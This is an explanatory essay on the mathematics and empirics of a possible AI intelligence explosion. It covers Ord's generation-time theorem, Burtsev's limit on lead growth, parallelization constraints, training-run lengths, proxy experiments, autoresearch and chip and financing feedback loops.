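In the earlier example of a closed loop that reaches infinity after 41 months, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the 20th doubling takes 12 hours and the 30th takes 23 minutes. No company could train, test and install a better model in 23 minutes. The equation allows this because it treats feedback as continuous. It assumes that an improvement takes no time to go round the loop, so every AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as soon as an algorithm gets slightly better.

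In practice, improvements feed back into research in steps. Researchers find a better algorithm, the company trains a new model with it, and only then can the new model start doing research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, calls the time each step takes the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

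Continuous equations work well when the steps are very short. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, and people often can't hear the separate steps. In AI research, a step could last months or years.

The table shows how much difference this makes. In the last column, the number of AI researchers rises only when a new model comes out, which happens every six months. Everything else is the same.

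| Month | A with continuous feedback | A with a new model every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 24 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| 36 | 68 | 12 |
| 48 | Infinite since month 41 | 88 |
| 60 | – | 9,100 |
| 66 | – | 2.1 million |

Growth in the last column keeps speeding up, but A never becomes infinite, because only finitely many steps have happened by any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

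Between months 60 and 66, A doubles every 23 days on average, although the generation time is still six months. A shrinking doubling time is therefore a sign of runaway growth, but it doesn't show that the growth is singular.

### Ord's theorem

Let Tₙ be the time the nth trip round the loop takes, and ΔAₙ the amount that trip adds to A. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

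T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

A passes every finite level within a finite time if and only if the loop completes infinitely many trips in that time and the gains from those trips add up without limit. If infinitely many trips would take an infinite time, only finitely many improvements can happen before any given date. If the total gain is bounded, A stays below some ceiling however many trips there are.

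For growth to become infinite in a finite time, the time each trip round the loop takes must shrink quickly towards zero. Suppose the first trip takes six months, the second three, the third two, and the nth 6/n. A thousand trips take 45 months and a million take 86, but the total has no limit, so growth never becomes infinite in a finite time, however much each trip adds. If each trip instead takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take 12 months. The four-year series that Chalmers credited to Solomonoff has a finite total for the same reason.

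The gains per trip matter much less for singular growth. They can even shrink, provided their sum has no limit. In one of Ord's examples, the nth trip adds only 1/n to A, and its length is proportional to 1/n^1.01, which shrinks just quickly enough for the total time to be finite. This growth is singular, but it could be very slow. If the first trip took six months, A would reach infinity after about 50 years, but after a million trips, almost seven years in, it would have gained only about 14 units. So the theorem can be used to tell whether growth is singular, but not how fast it is.

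A measure of AI progress can also become infinite without the AI's abilities becoming unlimited. Engineers measure reliability by the average time between failures. If an AI stopped making mistakes on some kind of task, that time would become infinite, but the AI's success rate would only have reached 100 percent. Ord warns that an infinite METR time horizon would likewise mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's benchmark, and that the AI might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

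### A loop with a one-month floor

If every trip round the loop takes at least some minimum time, the first condition fails and singular growth is impossible, but growth can still be very fast. Suppose each trip doubles A, the first takes six months, and each later trip takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of one month.

| Trip | A afterwards | Length with floor (months) | Date with floor (month) | Date without floor (month) |
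|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 11.5 | 11.25 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 12.5 | 11.63 |
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 13.5 | 11.81 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 17.5 | 11.99 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1 | 27.5 | 30 seconds before month 12 |

Without the floor, A reaches infinity at month 12. With the floor, the acceleration ends after ten and a half months, and A then doubles every month, a 4,096-fold gain each year. At the original pace of one doubling every six months, the gain would be fourfold a year.

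The floor strongly affects how long large gains take. A thousandfold gain takes 17.5 months with a one-month floor and 33 months with a three-month floor. Lowering the floor from a month to a week makes less difference, cutting the time to just under 13 months, because the first few trips round the loop take up most of that time.

Ord thinks the time round the loop very likely has a minimum. Some loops are already very short, since an agent can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds. But this improves only a small part of the system, and he expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better pre-training methods take months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. AI might shorten each of these loops a great deal, but probably not below some minimum.

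The same argument applies to economic models that predict a date for infinite growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. If real research has a minimum generation time, it must diverge from the simulation before the predicted singularity.

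### Ord's phases

Ord derives a likely course for an explosion from these two limits, on generation time and on A itself. It begins with a human-speed exponential, in which people do the research and A grows at a steady percentage rate. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time can't fall any further, A grows at a new steady percentage rate, in a machine-speed exponential. Finally, growth slows and A levels off.

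The plateau could be well below the highest physically possible level of intelligence. Silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data each have their own limits, so two intelligence explosions that began with different technologies might end at different levels.

The machine-speed exponential resembles Hanson's faster steady rate, but it doesn't depend on the easy improvements running out. In Ord's account, growth stops accelerating because each trip round the loop takes as long as the last.

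The machine-speed exponential depends on each trip round the loop multiplying A by the same factor. Ord finds this plausible but has no measurements of it. If each trip added a fixed amount instead, A would rise in a straight line once the generation time reached its floor. In the example with a new model every six months, the gains per trip rise from 1.3-fold to 225-fold, so growth keeps speeding up even though the generation time never changes. A floor on generation time rules out singular growth in every case, but it leads to steady exponential growth only if A is multiplied by the same factor on each trip.

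Ord also doubts that anyone could tell early on which course an explosion was taking. His two conditions concern the whole future of the loop, and later trips round the loop can offset earlier slow or fast ones. A loop strength above 1 over a few months is some evidence that growth will run away, but it can't show whether growth will be singular. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

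In July 2026 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. He stressed the "probably", and he doesn't find this very reassuring. Even a constant tenfold speed-up in research from AI would bring a decade of progress every year.

### Burtsev's limit on amplification

Ord's theorem says when growth can reach infinity. A result by Burtsev puts a number on how much a delay slows the loop before then. Suppose an AI company makes a small extra improvement, beyond what it would otherwise have achieved. Burtsev asks how quickly the resulting lead grows as the improvement goes round the loop again and again. If R is the reproduction number, τ (tau) is the delay before an improvement returns as better research, and g is the growth rate of the lead, then

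g + m = m × R × e^(−gτ)

Here m is the pace of progress multiplied by the rate at which progress makes research harder. More researchers or more computing power raise m. Dividing both sides by m gives

R × e^(−gτ) = 1 + g/m

If the lead is growing, the right-hand side is more than 1, so e^(gτ) must be less than R. Taking logarithms gives

g < (ln R) / τ

More research effort doesn't raise this limit. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the lead can at most double every six months, or quadruple every year. When the pace of research, m, is 1 per year, the lead grows 1.7-fold a year. Raising m tenfold increases this to 3.2-fold, and raising it a hundredfold increases it to 3.9-fold.

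Halving the delay τ raises the limit on growth as much as squaring R does, so a loop with an R of 2 and a three-month delay has the same limit as one with an R of 4 and a six-month delay. With an R of 1.1 and a six-month delay, the lead grows by at most 21 percent a year, so a loop just past the threshold would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress.

The limit applies to the growth of a small lead, not to AI capability as a whole. In Burtsev's equations, extra effort still speeds up progress in direct proportion, because people and chips contribute to progress without going round the loop. The limit rises if R rises. Burtsev chose six months as a plausible delay and did not measure it.

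### Why a million copies are not a million times as fast

Extra effort may stop helping even sooner, because only so much research can usefully happen at once. In the Jones equation, crowding weakens the effect of extra researchers but never stops it. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast, and a trillion times as many make it a million times as fast. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He gives the example of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers joined the team, they could not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over.

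Some research steps have to wait for the results of others. Suppose a project needs 20 experiments, each lasting a week and each with two possible outcomes, and the outcome determines which experiment comes next. One researcher needs 20 weeks. A large enough team could finish in one week by running every experiment that might be needed, but there are about a million of them, because the number of possible paths doubles at each step. A million copies of the researcher would therefore make the project 20 times as fast. If each experiment has to build on the model that the previous one produced, even this speedup is impossible.

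Trammell identifies two sources of the problem in AI research. Some calculations in training runs and experiments depend on earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten each one. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find.

He therefore adds another input to the usual models, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes anything that helps more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. His central assumption is

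effective research input = the smaller of N and P

where N is the raw research input and P is the most that current parallelization technology can put to use. If P is enough for 1,000 researchers, hiring the next 999,000 achieves nothing until P rises.

Growth in a closed loop depends on how quickly P rises. If P keeps up with the research workforce, the usual result holds. If P rises more slowly than the workforce but still faster than research gets harder, growth runs away more gradually. If P rises only fast enough to offset the added difficulty, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

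If P limits research from the start, the technology with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 illustrates all three cases. When each doubling of A also doubles P, the doublings take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, as before. When each doubling of A raises P by 68 percent, they take 12, 10.1, 8.5 and 7.1 months. At 41 percent, they all take 12 months, and below that each takes longer than the last. Since r is 2 throughout this example, an r above 1 is still necessary for runaway growth but no longer sufficient.

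Nobody has measured how quickly P rises for AI research. Trammell thinks that in the past it usually rose quickly enough for a shortage of researchers to be the tighter limit. He also expects it to jump when AI replaces people, because copies of a model should be easier to coordinate. Further gains after that would need separate research. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, such as training a small language model more efficiently. This would show at what group size extra agents stop helping, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

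Trammell's argument applies to the number of researchers, but software researchers could also think faster, which saves time even on decisions that have to follow one another. With better judgement, they could also choose the right experiment sooner and so need fewer steps. Trammell accepts that AI could speed up research in these ways, and adds that AI teams could become more varied in how they think. At present, copies of one model tend to share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he doesn't think the usual evidence is enough to establish this or to predict when it would happen.

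Faster thinking alone would not shorten training and testing. If those take up half of a six-month generation time, AI researchers who think 30 times as fast as people, as in Forethought's simulation, would cut it to just over three months. To reach a floor of one month, they would have to find quicker ways to train and test models.

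## Training runs and small experiments as limits on cycle time

A change to an AI model starts as an idea and some code. Researchers first try it in a proxy experiment, a small, short training run used to predict the change's effect at full scale. They then try it on larger models. If it still works, it goes into the next full pre-training run, followed by post-training, testing and release.

AI companies don't publish how long these steps take. The table's figure for full pre-training comes from Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson. Most of the other figures come from work on much smaller models, namely *nanochat*, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for training small language models, and *Athanor* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents did the post-training.

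| Step | Example of how long it takes | What automation can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Idea and code | Minutes for an AI agent | Nearly all of it |
| Proxy experiment | 5 minutes for a 12-layer model | Time lost on badly chosen runs |
| Larger trial | 2 to 3 hours for a model as capable as GPT-2 | Time lost on badly chosen runs |
| Full pre-training | About 3 months for a frontier model | Little, without better algorithms |
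| Post-training | 104 hours for a small model | Choosing data and methods |
| Testing and release | Little public information | Running the tests and reading the results |

Researchers can work on new ideas while a model is training, but those ideas have to wait for the next run. Suppose a company starts a three-month pre-training run every three months and then spends a month on post-training and testing. A new idea waits six weeks on average for a run to start, so the model that uses it is ready an average of five and a half months after the discovery. If AI researchers find ten times as many ideas, each new model improves by more, but the average delay before an idea produces a better AI researcher is still five and a half months.

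Release dates are a poor guide to this delay. In March 2025, Forethought put the gap between frontier models at one to two years. It has since shrunk to months. Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026. By 16 September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* was comparing Claude Fable 5.1 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. But a release may be an existing model with more post-training, and a company can use a new model for research before selling it.

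### The longest training run worth starting

In 2022, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *The longest training run*, asked how long a company should train a model that has to be ready by a given date. An early start gives the run more time. A late start gives it better chips and algorithms. If these improve at a combined, continuously compounded rate of g per year, a run of L years does an amount of useful computation proportional to

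L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run is 1/g, where g is the rate of progress, so faster progress makes the best run shorter. At the rates used in a 2022 analysis, the best length was 3.6 years if only chips improved and 1.2 years if algorithms improved too.

Epoch AI later updated the rates. Each year, algorithms were becoming three times as efficient and a dollar was buying 1.35 times as much computation. Together these rates give a g of 1.4, so the longest sensible run is 1/1.4 years, or 8.6 months. Frontier runs were shorter than that but had grown about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. On that trend they would reach the limit around 2027, though the estimate ranges from 2025 to 2029.

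A company loses surprisingly little by choosing a shorter run. At these rates, a six-month run does 94 percent as much useful computation as a run of the best length, and a three-month run does 67 percent.

If faster research made algorithmic efficiency double every 23 days instead of every seven and a half months, or ten times as fast, the best length for a training run would fall to about one month under the same formula. Anyone who started a longer run would finish with an outdated algorithm. Companies would therefore have a reason to shorten their runs even if they ignored the feedback loop.

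Training runs have so far become longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs. A company with a fixed number of chips that shortened its runs would have to make up the lost computation with better algorithms.

### Spending better algorithms on shorter runs

Davidson's analysis starts from a trade-off between model quality and training time. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model, a company can use the same chips to train a better model in three months or an equally good one in six weeks.

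Cutting a training run from three months to one means giving up the equivalent of a threefold gain in efficiency, which is about a year of algorithmic progress at Epoch AI's rate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold gain adds 15 ECI points, so the new model would score about 7 points lower than it would have after the full three months. In return, every later improvement would arrive two months sooner.

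Davidson's rough median estimate is that, without retraining, software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, the company also needs one more doubling to halve its training time, so the pace doubles after six doublings and acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. In this calculation, retraining slows the acceleration but never stops it. The delay matters most in the most explosive scenarios, because if software would otherwise need only one doubling, retraining raises that to two.

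If one doubling of efficiency in six goes towards speed, as in Davidson's proportions, a thousandfold gain in efficiency shortens a 90-day run to about four weeks. After a 100-billion-fold gain, which is Forethought's median guess for the limit of what software can do, a run would still take more than a day. Ord's theorem requires training time to approach zero for singular growth, and on these figures software would run out of improvements long before that happened.

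Davidson also built simple spreadsheet models. They start when AI has just automated AI research and software is improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months it takes for capabilities to become infinite in the models.

| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
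| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

These delays are much longer than 20 percent because the spreadsheets assume full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. The simpler calculation assumes companies have been shortening their runs as research sped up. Retraining would therefore slow progress more after a sudden breakthrough than after gradual automation. Davidson concludes that an explosion within ten months is unlikely unless runs have already become much shorter or companies can make large gains without new pre-training.

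The spreadsheets may still be too optimistic about some kinds of progress. In them, the company can keep training its existing model, so it never loses earlier work. A new network design may force it to start again, and Ege Erdil built a version of the spreadsheet model that requires this. Davidson also assumes that halving the computation halves the time, which fails if a run contains a long chain of steps that must happen in order.

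### Improvements that need no new pre-training

Some improvements don't require a long training run. Better prompts, better tools and software that runs a model more cheaply can take effect immediately, and post-training often takes much less time than pre-training. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind occasionally raised performance on particular tasks as much as using about a hundred times more training computation would.

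Improvements made after pre-training can be large. They account for most of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3, for example. If each round of these improvements takes a company two weeks, it can complete six rounds during a three-month pre-training run.

*Athanor* tests whether agents can do this work. Four agents started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pre-trained model that can only continue text. In 104 hours and for about $12,000, they turned it into an assistant that scored 67.3 on the tests they used during development and 48.2 on tests held back until later. The assistant that Qwen's developer built from the same base scored 66.5 and 47.9.

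This shows that agents can repeat what skilled people have done, in days and on a small budget. It is weaker evidence that agents can improve the best models. The agents did not ask a stronger model for help, but stronger models had produced much of the public data they used, and a company at the frontier has no stronger model to draw on. The base model also had only 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the result is little evidence about much larger models.

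It is unclear how long a loop could run on post-training alone. Ord expects quick improvements to run out if the underlying model stays the same, whereas Davidson thinks they might be large enough for a very fast explosion. The progress from GPT-4o to o3 shows that such improvements can continue for more than one release, but people made them, using a growing supply of chips.

### What small models can predict about large ones

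Proxy experiments rely on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as it grows. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A common formula is

loss = E + a/p^u + b/d^v

Here p is the number of parameters and d is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large p and d became. Researchers train several small models, use the results to estimate E and the other constants, and then use those constants to predict the loss of a larger model.

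Small models take much less computation to train because the computation for a run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, so halving both cuts it by three-quarters. By this rule, one run with a billion parameters uses as much computation as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *Small-Scale Experiments*).

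They used small models to revisit where in a transformer to put the normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal numbers in a manageable range. The field had taken nearly three years to settle this question. The table shows how many models they trained and how much compute this took, measured in billion-parameter runs.

| Parameters | Models trained | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 639 | 0.01 |
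| 34 million | 640 | 0.6 |
| 134 million | 256 | 4 |

The whole experiment cost less than five billion-parameter runs. A single run with 100 billion parameters would cost about 2,000 times as much.

Many researchers distrust experiments this small because the results often fail to carry over to larger models. Lourie and colleagues blame poor tuning of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law. The law became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Small models are also more sensitive to these settings. Only 7.9 percent of random combinations came close to the best result with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent with 134 million.

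Tuning need not slow a closed loop much, because researchers can tune small models in parallel, which takes more computation but hardly any more time. Automated researchers could also do it without tiring. The settings found on small models can carry over to larger ones. Some methods define the settings so that the best values stay the same at every size, while others find the best values at several sizes and extend the trend. Neither kind of method has to be perfect, because larger models tolerate small errors in their settings better.

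Predictions get worse the further they extend beyond the data. Lourie and colleagues accurately predicted the loss of a model with 268 million parameters using models with up to 34 million. When they extrapolated further, small errors in the data grew, and estimates of E varied wildly from one sample to the next. In the normalisation experiment, one design was better at every size near the data. But if each design had its own E, the formula predicted that the other would eventually overtake it. Lourie and colleagues chose the first design because it was also easier to tune, which agrees with what the field does today. Unlike them, a researcher testing a new idea would not know the answer in advance.

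Their method also leaves out research on training data. A model's loss is a good measure of its abilities only if the data stays the same, since some text is easier to predict. This gap is serious because Patel and Han found that better data contributed more than better designs to progress in pre-training.

Other experiments suggest that small models can still help with choosing data. In *AutoData* (2026), agents spent a few hundred steps searching for ways to select training text, testing each on a small GPT-2-type model. Their best methods beat ones designed by people and carried over to models of several larger sizes. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared selections of fine-tuning data on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, with more mixed results. The two best selections on the small model were also the two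 best on the large one, in reverse order. But the selection that came third on the small model fell to fifth on the large one, behind two that had scored lower on the small model. Testing only on the small model could have produced a good shortlist here, but could not have reliably identified the best selection.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The most valuable ideas may be the hardest to spot on small models. An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the gain came from by removing individual innovations from a small transformer and measuring how much more computation it then needed. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and adding published estimates for others brought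 the total to less than a hundredfold.

They found most of the rest in the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach a modest level of performance, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times as much. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the training budgets of 2023, an early transformer recipe had a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM. A better balance between model size and data added a factor of 3.7, and all the other innovations together added 2.6:

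352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Measured in doublings, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of this gain. 

A researcher who tested the transformer on one small model might have mistaken it for an ordinary improvement. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a shortage of computing power could prevent researchers from discovering algorithms like it, as well as from benefiting from them. Some algorithms might even improve large models while making small ones worse.

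Their results also complicate the plan to use efficiency gains to shorten runs. If an algorithm's advantage shrinks as runs use less computation, a company that keeps shortening its runs gains less from each new algorithm of this kind. Halving the training time could then require more than the one doubling of efficiency that Davidson allows for.

Some measured progress may not require new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same kind of transformer every year with more computation. Its algorithms appear to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with computation, but they don't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. A closed loop with a fixed number of chips would not make this kind of progress.

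But the study is also evidence that small experiments can find such algorithms. Its largest model had only 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues could see the transformer's advantage grow because they compared models of several sizes. AI researchers could do the same for every promising idea, using little compute compared with a full run. Their task would be harder, though, because Gundlach and colleagues already knew which idea had turned out to matter.

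The 352-fold figure is less certain than the trend behind it. It is extrapolated from small models to far larger runs, and better settings could plausibly have narrowed the gap between the two designs, given how sensitive Lourie and colleagues found small models to be to their settings. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two scale-dependent changes still explain most of the gain if the difference between the trends is a quarter larger or smaller. They did not test changes in data or anything after 2023, so their result may not apply to reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress.

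### Autoresearch: a loop that takes minutes

In March 2026, Karpathy let an AI agent improve the training of a small language model on its own, using a system he called autoresearch. The agent changed the code, trained the model for five minutes, kept the change if the loss fell, and then tried something else. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

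He then applied all 20 to a larger model and cut its training time by 11 percent, so the gains carried over, at least for a modest increase in size. Six rounds of 11 percent cuts would halve the training time, though the cuts would probably get smaller in later rounds.

The larger model was an entry in a public contest to match GPT-2 as quickly as possible. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy writes that OpenAI needed 168 hours and about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. By January 2026 he could do better in 3.04 hours for about $73, thanks to better chips and algorithms. By early March the record was 2.02 hours. The software company Apidog credits autoresearch with later changes that cut it by 18 percent, to 1.65 hours. People had just made a larger cut, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, by switching to a better dataset. The agent could not have made that change because it could edit only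 the training code.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, software that companies have used for years to search for better designs and settings. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, because an agent can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. He acknowledged that the work is much more complex at a leading company than in his project, where the agent had to handle 630 lines of code.

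Autoresearch is not yet a closed loop, because the agent was improving a different and much weaker model, and a better copy of GPT-2 can't do AI research. The gains would feed back into the research only if they also worked on a model like the one that powers the agent. The contest model takes roughly 25 to 35 times as long to train as *nanochat*'s five-minute test model on the same machine. A three-month run takes about 26,000 times as long as the five-minute run, on far more chips.

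A fixed time limit can also reward changes that suit only short runs. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents made seven improvements to a similar model. Some fitted more training steps into the five-minute limit, and one nearly doubled the number of parameters. A larger model may be the right choice for a five-minute run, but that is little evidence about the best design for a three-month run.

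*Rehearse* (2026) gave its agents 30 minutes per experiment. Its system proposed several ideas at a time, predicted which would work best and ran only that one. After 30 experiments it had reduced the loss by 8.9 percent, compared with 3.3 percent for an agent that ran each idea as it came. This supports the view that careful thinking can replace some experiments. But much of the early difference came from finding sooner that a smaller batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each update) worked better. In the GPT-2 contest, Karpathy had set a record by making the batch larger. The best batch size seems to depend on the model and the length of the run, so an agent could easily go wrong by reusing one that worked in a different setting.

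An agent made this kind of mistake in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026). It tuned an image-recognition model with 5.8 million parameters, then moved to one with 22 million and a harder set of images. Switching off the blending of pairs of training images had raised the first model's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points, but switching it on raised the second model's by 0.77 points. The agent kept its old settings until a person prompted it to check them. Both the model and the images had changed, so size may not be the cause of the reversal, but the agent failed to notice either difference.

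Karpathy proposes having many agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". If each trial lasts a tenth as long as the next, all the trials before a 90-day run take about ten days in total. Better proxy experiments could shorten those ten days and make the full run more likely to succeed, but they can't replace it, because the company still has to train the model that will do the next round of research.

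## Whether a wider loop can supply the missing inputs

Automated researchers could try to end a shortage as well as work around it. If they run short of chips, AI could help design better ones, build the factories that make them and earn the money to buy them. Whether growth runs away would then depend on more than software, but growth would also be slower, because chips and power stations take longer to make than algorithms.

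### Three loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and ways of using models. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them, so that the same factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more factories, and mine and transport the materials. The table also gives Forethought's rough odds that each loop would sustain accelerating progress on its own.

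| Loop | Return to research (r) | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1 | 50% | About 3 months to train a model |
| Chip technology | About 4 | 65% | Many months to adapt factories and make enough chips |
| Chip production | Above 1 | 80% | Years to build factories |

Forethought reaches an r of 4 by starting from the return of about 3 to thinking alone in chip research. It roughly doubles this because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models, then lowers it because easy improvements will run out. The r could be below 4 if experts are right that today's chip technology is close to its limits.

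The argument for chip production is simpler. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, which gives an r of 1 even if the design stays the same. Better designs raise r above 1, and scarce raw materials lower it. Forethought expects new methods to make up for the scarcity, as they have in the past.

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75 percent if the software and chip technology loops work together, and at 90 percent with all three. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be higher, at about 83 and 97 percent. But they could fail for the same reason. For example, if extra computing power stopped making AI more intelligent, both chip loops would weaken. These odds are judgements that leave out regulation and conflict.

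A loop that is more likely to sustain acceleration doesn't necessarily have more room to grow. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that software could raise effective compute by about 13 factors of ten before reaching its limits (Forethought's later simulation used a median of 11). Chip technology could add 6 more, and chip production another 5 on Earth.

### Why the stronger loops are slower

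A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but one batch of better chips changes little while most of the world's AI runs on older ones. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, which suggests it would take about a year to make as many chips as already exist. Making them faster than that requires new factories.

The slower loops will probably also close later. AI companies know their own work well and can record it as training data. But much of what chip engineers know passes from person to person, and they test their ideas on physical equipment. Automating chip production also requires capable robots.

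Burtsev's limit on how fast a small lead can grow depends heavily on the delay. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and an improvement takes three months to go round the loop, the lead can grow at most fivefold a year. If the reproduction number is 4 but the delay is three years, it can grow at most 1.6-fold a year, even though the loop is much further past the threshold.

A company in a hurry would therefore start with software and turn to chips as software improvements ran out. If a software explosion stalled, a slower one driven by better chips could still follow.

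### Sectors that improve one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek) models research as a network of sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better chips speed up the search for algorithms. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth runs away if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

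Two sectors can produce runaway growth together even when neither could do so alone. Suppose, for example, that AI does all the research in software, where r is 0.8. In chip research r is 4, but people still do most of the work, so 1 percent more AI labour adds only 0.1 percent to the research effort. The loop strengths are 0.8 for software and 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 for chips, both below 1.

Suppose software improves by 2 percent a month and chips by 1 percent. Both increase the number of AI researchers a company can run, so AI labour grows by about 3 percent, which sustains growth of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 percent in software and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 percent in chips. Both rates are a fifth higher than before, so growth speeds up. If chips had not improved, the 2 percent growth in software would have sustained only 1.6 percent growth in software, and progress would have slowed.

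The table shows how much growth each improvement can sustain in each sector.

| | From 1% better software | From 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software growth | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Chip growth | 0.4% | 0.4% |

These four numbers form a matrix. When growth rates are in the right proportion, in this example 2 to 1, multiplying them by the matrix scales them all by the same factor. The largest such factor, here 1.2, is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. For any number of sectors, growth runs away if the dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1.

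For two sectors that would each fade alone, the condition is

b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

Here a and d are the strengths of the two loops on their own, and b and c are the effects of each sector on the other. In the example, 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 is greater than 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Each sector has to help the other. If better software sped up chip research but better chips didn't improve software, b × c would be zero and growth would fade.

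As a shortcut, Forethought adds up the r values of the loops and checks whether the total exceeds 1. This gives the right answer when every improvement adds to the same supply of AI labour, as it does here, where the total is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The sum overstates the loops' combined strength when the sectors help each other less than they help themselves.

### Paying for the next round

In the economic part of the loop, companies use chips to run AI, sell its work and buy more chips with the revenue. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, frontier AI companies have been increasing their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. The article considers the evidence stronger for this hardware loop than for the algorithmic one.

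In the middle of those ranges, revenue grew by about 1.2 percent for every 1 percent of extra computing power. If the extra chips had caused all of that growth, and companies spent a constant share of revenue on chips at a constant price, the financing loop would produce runaway growth even without better software.

But algorithms were improving too. If their efficiency tripled each year, and a gain in efficiency raises revenue as much as a proportionate increase in chips, then revenue grew by only 0.64 percent for each 1 percent of extra effective compute. A financing loop of that strength would fade on its own, but combined with a closed software loop it could produce runaway growth if software had an r above 0.36, a much lower threshold than 1.

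Past revenue may not be a reliable guide to this, because investors have paid for much of the expansion. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had together raised roughly $94 billion by October 2025. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that competition could lower prices and that extra AI work could become less valuable. The calculation also assumes that a company with more money can always get more chips and the electricity to run them.

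### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches a singularity within six years. They calibrated it to trends in AI progress and assumed that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors.

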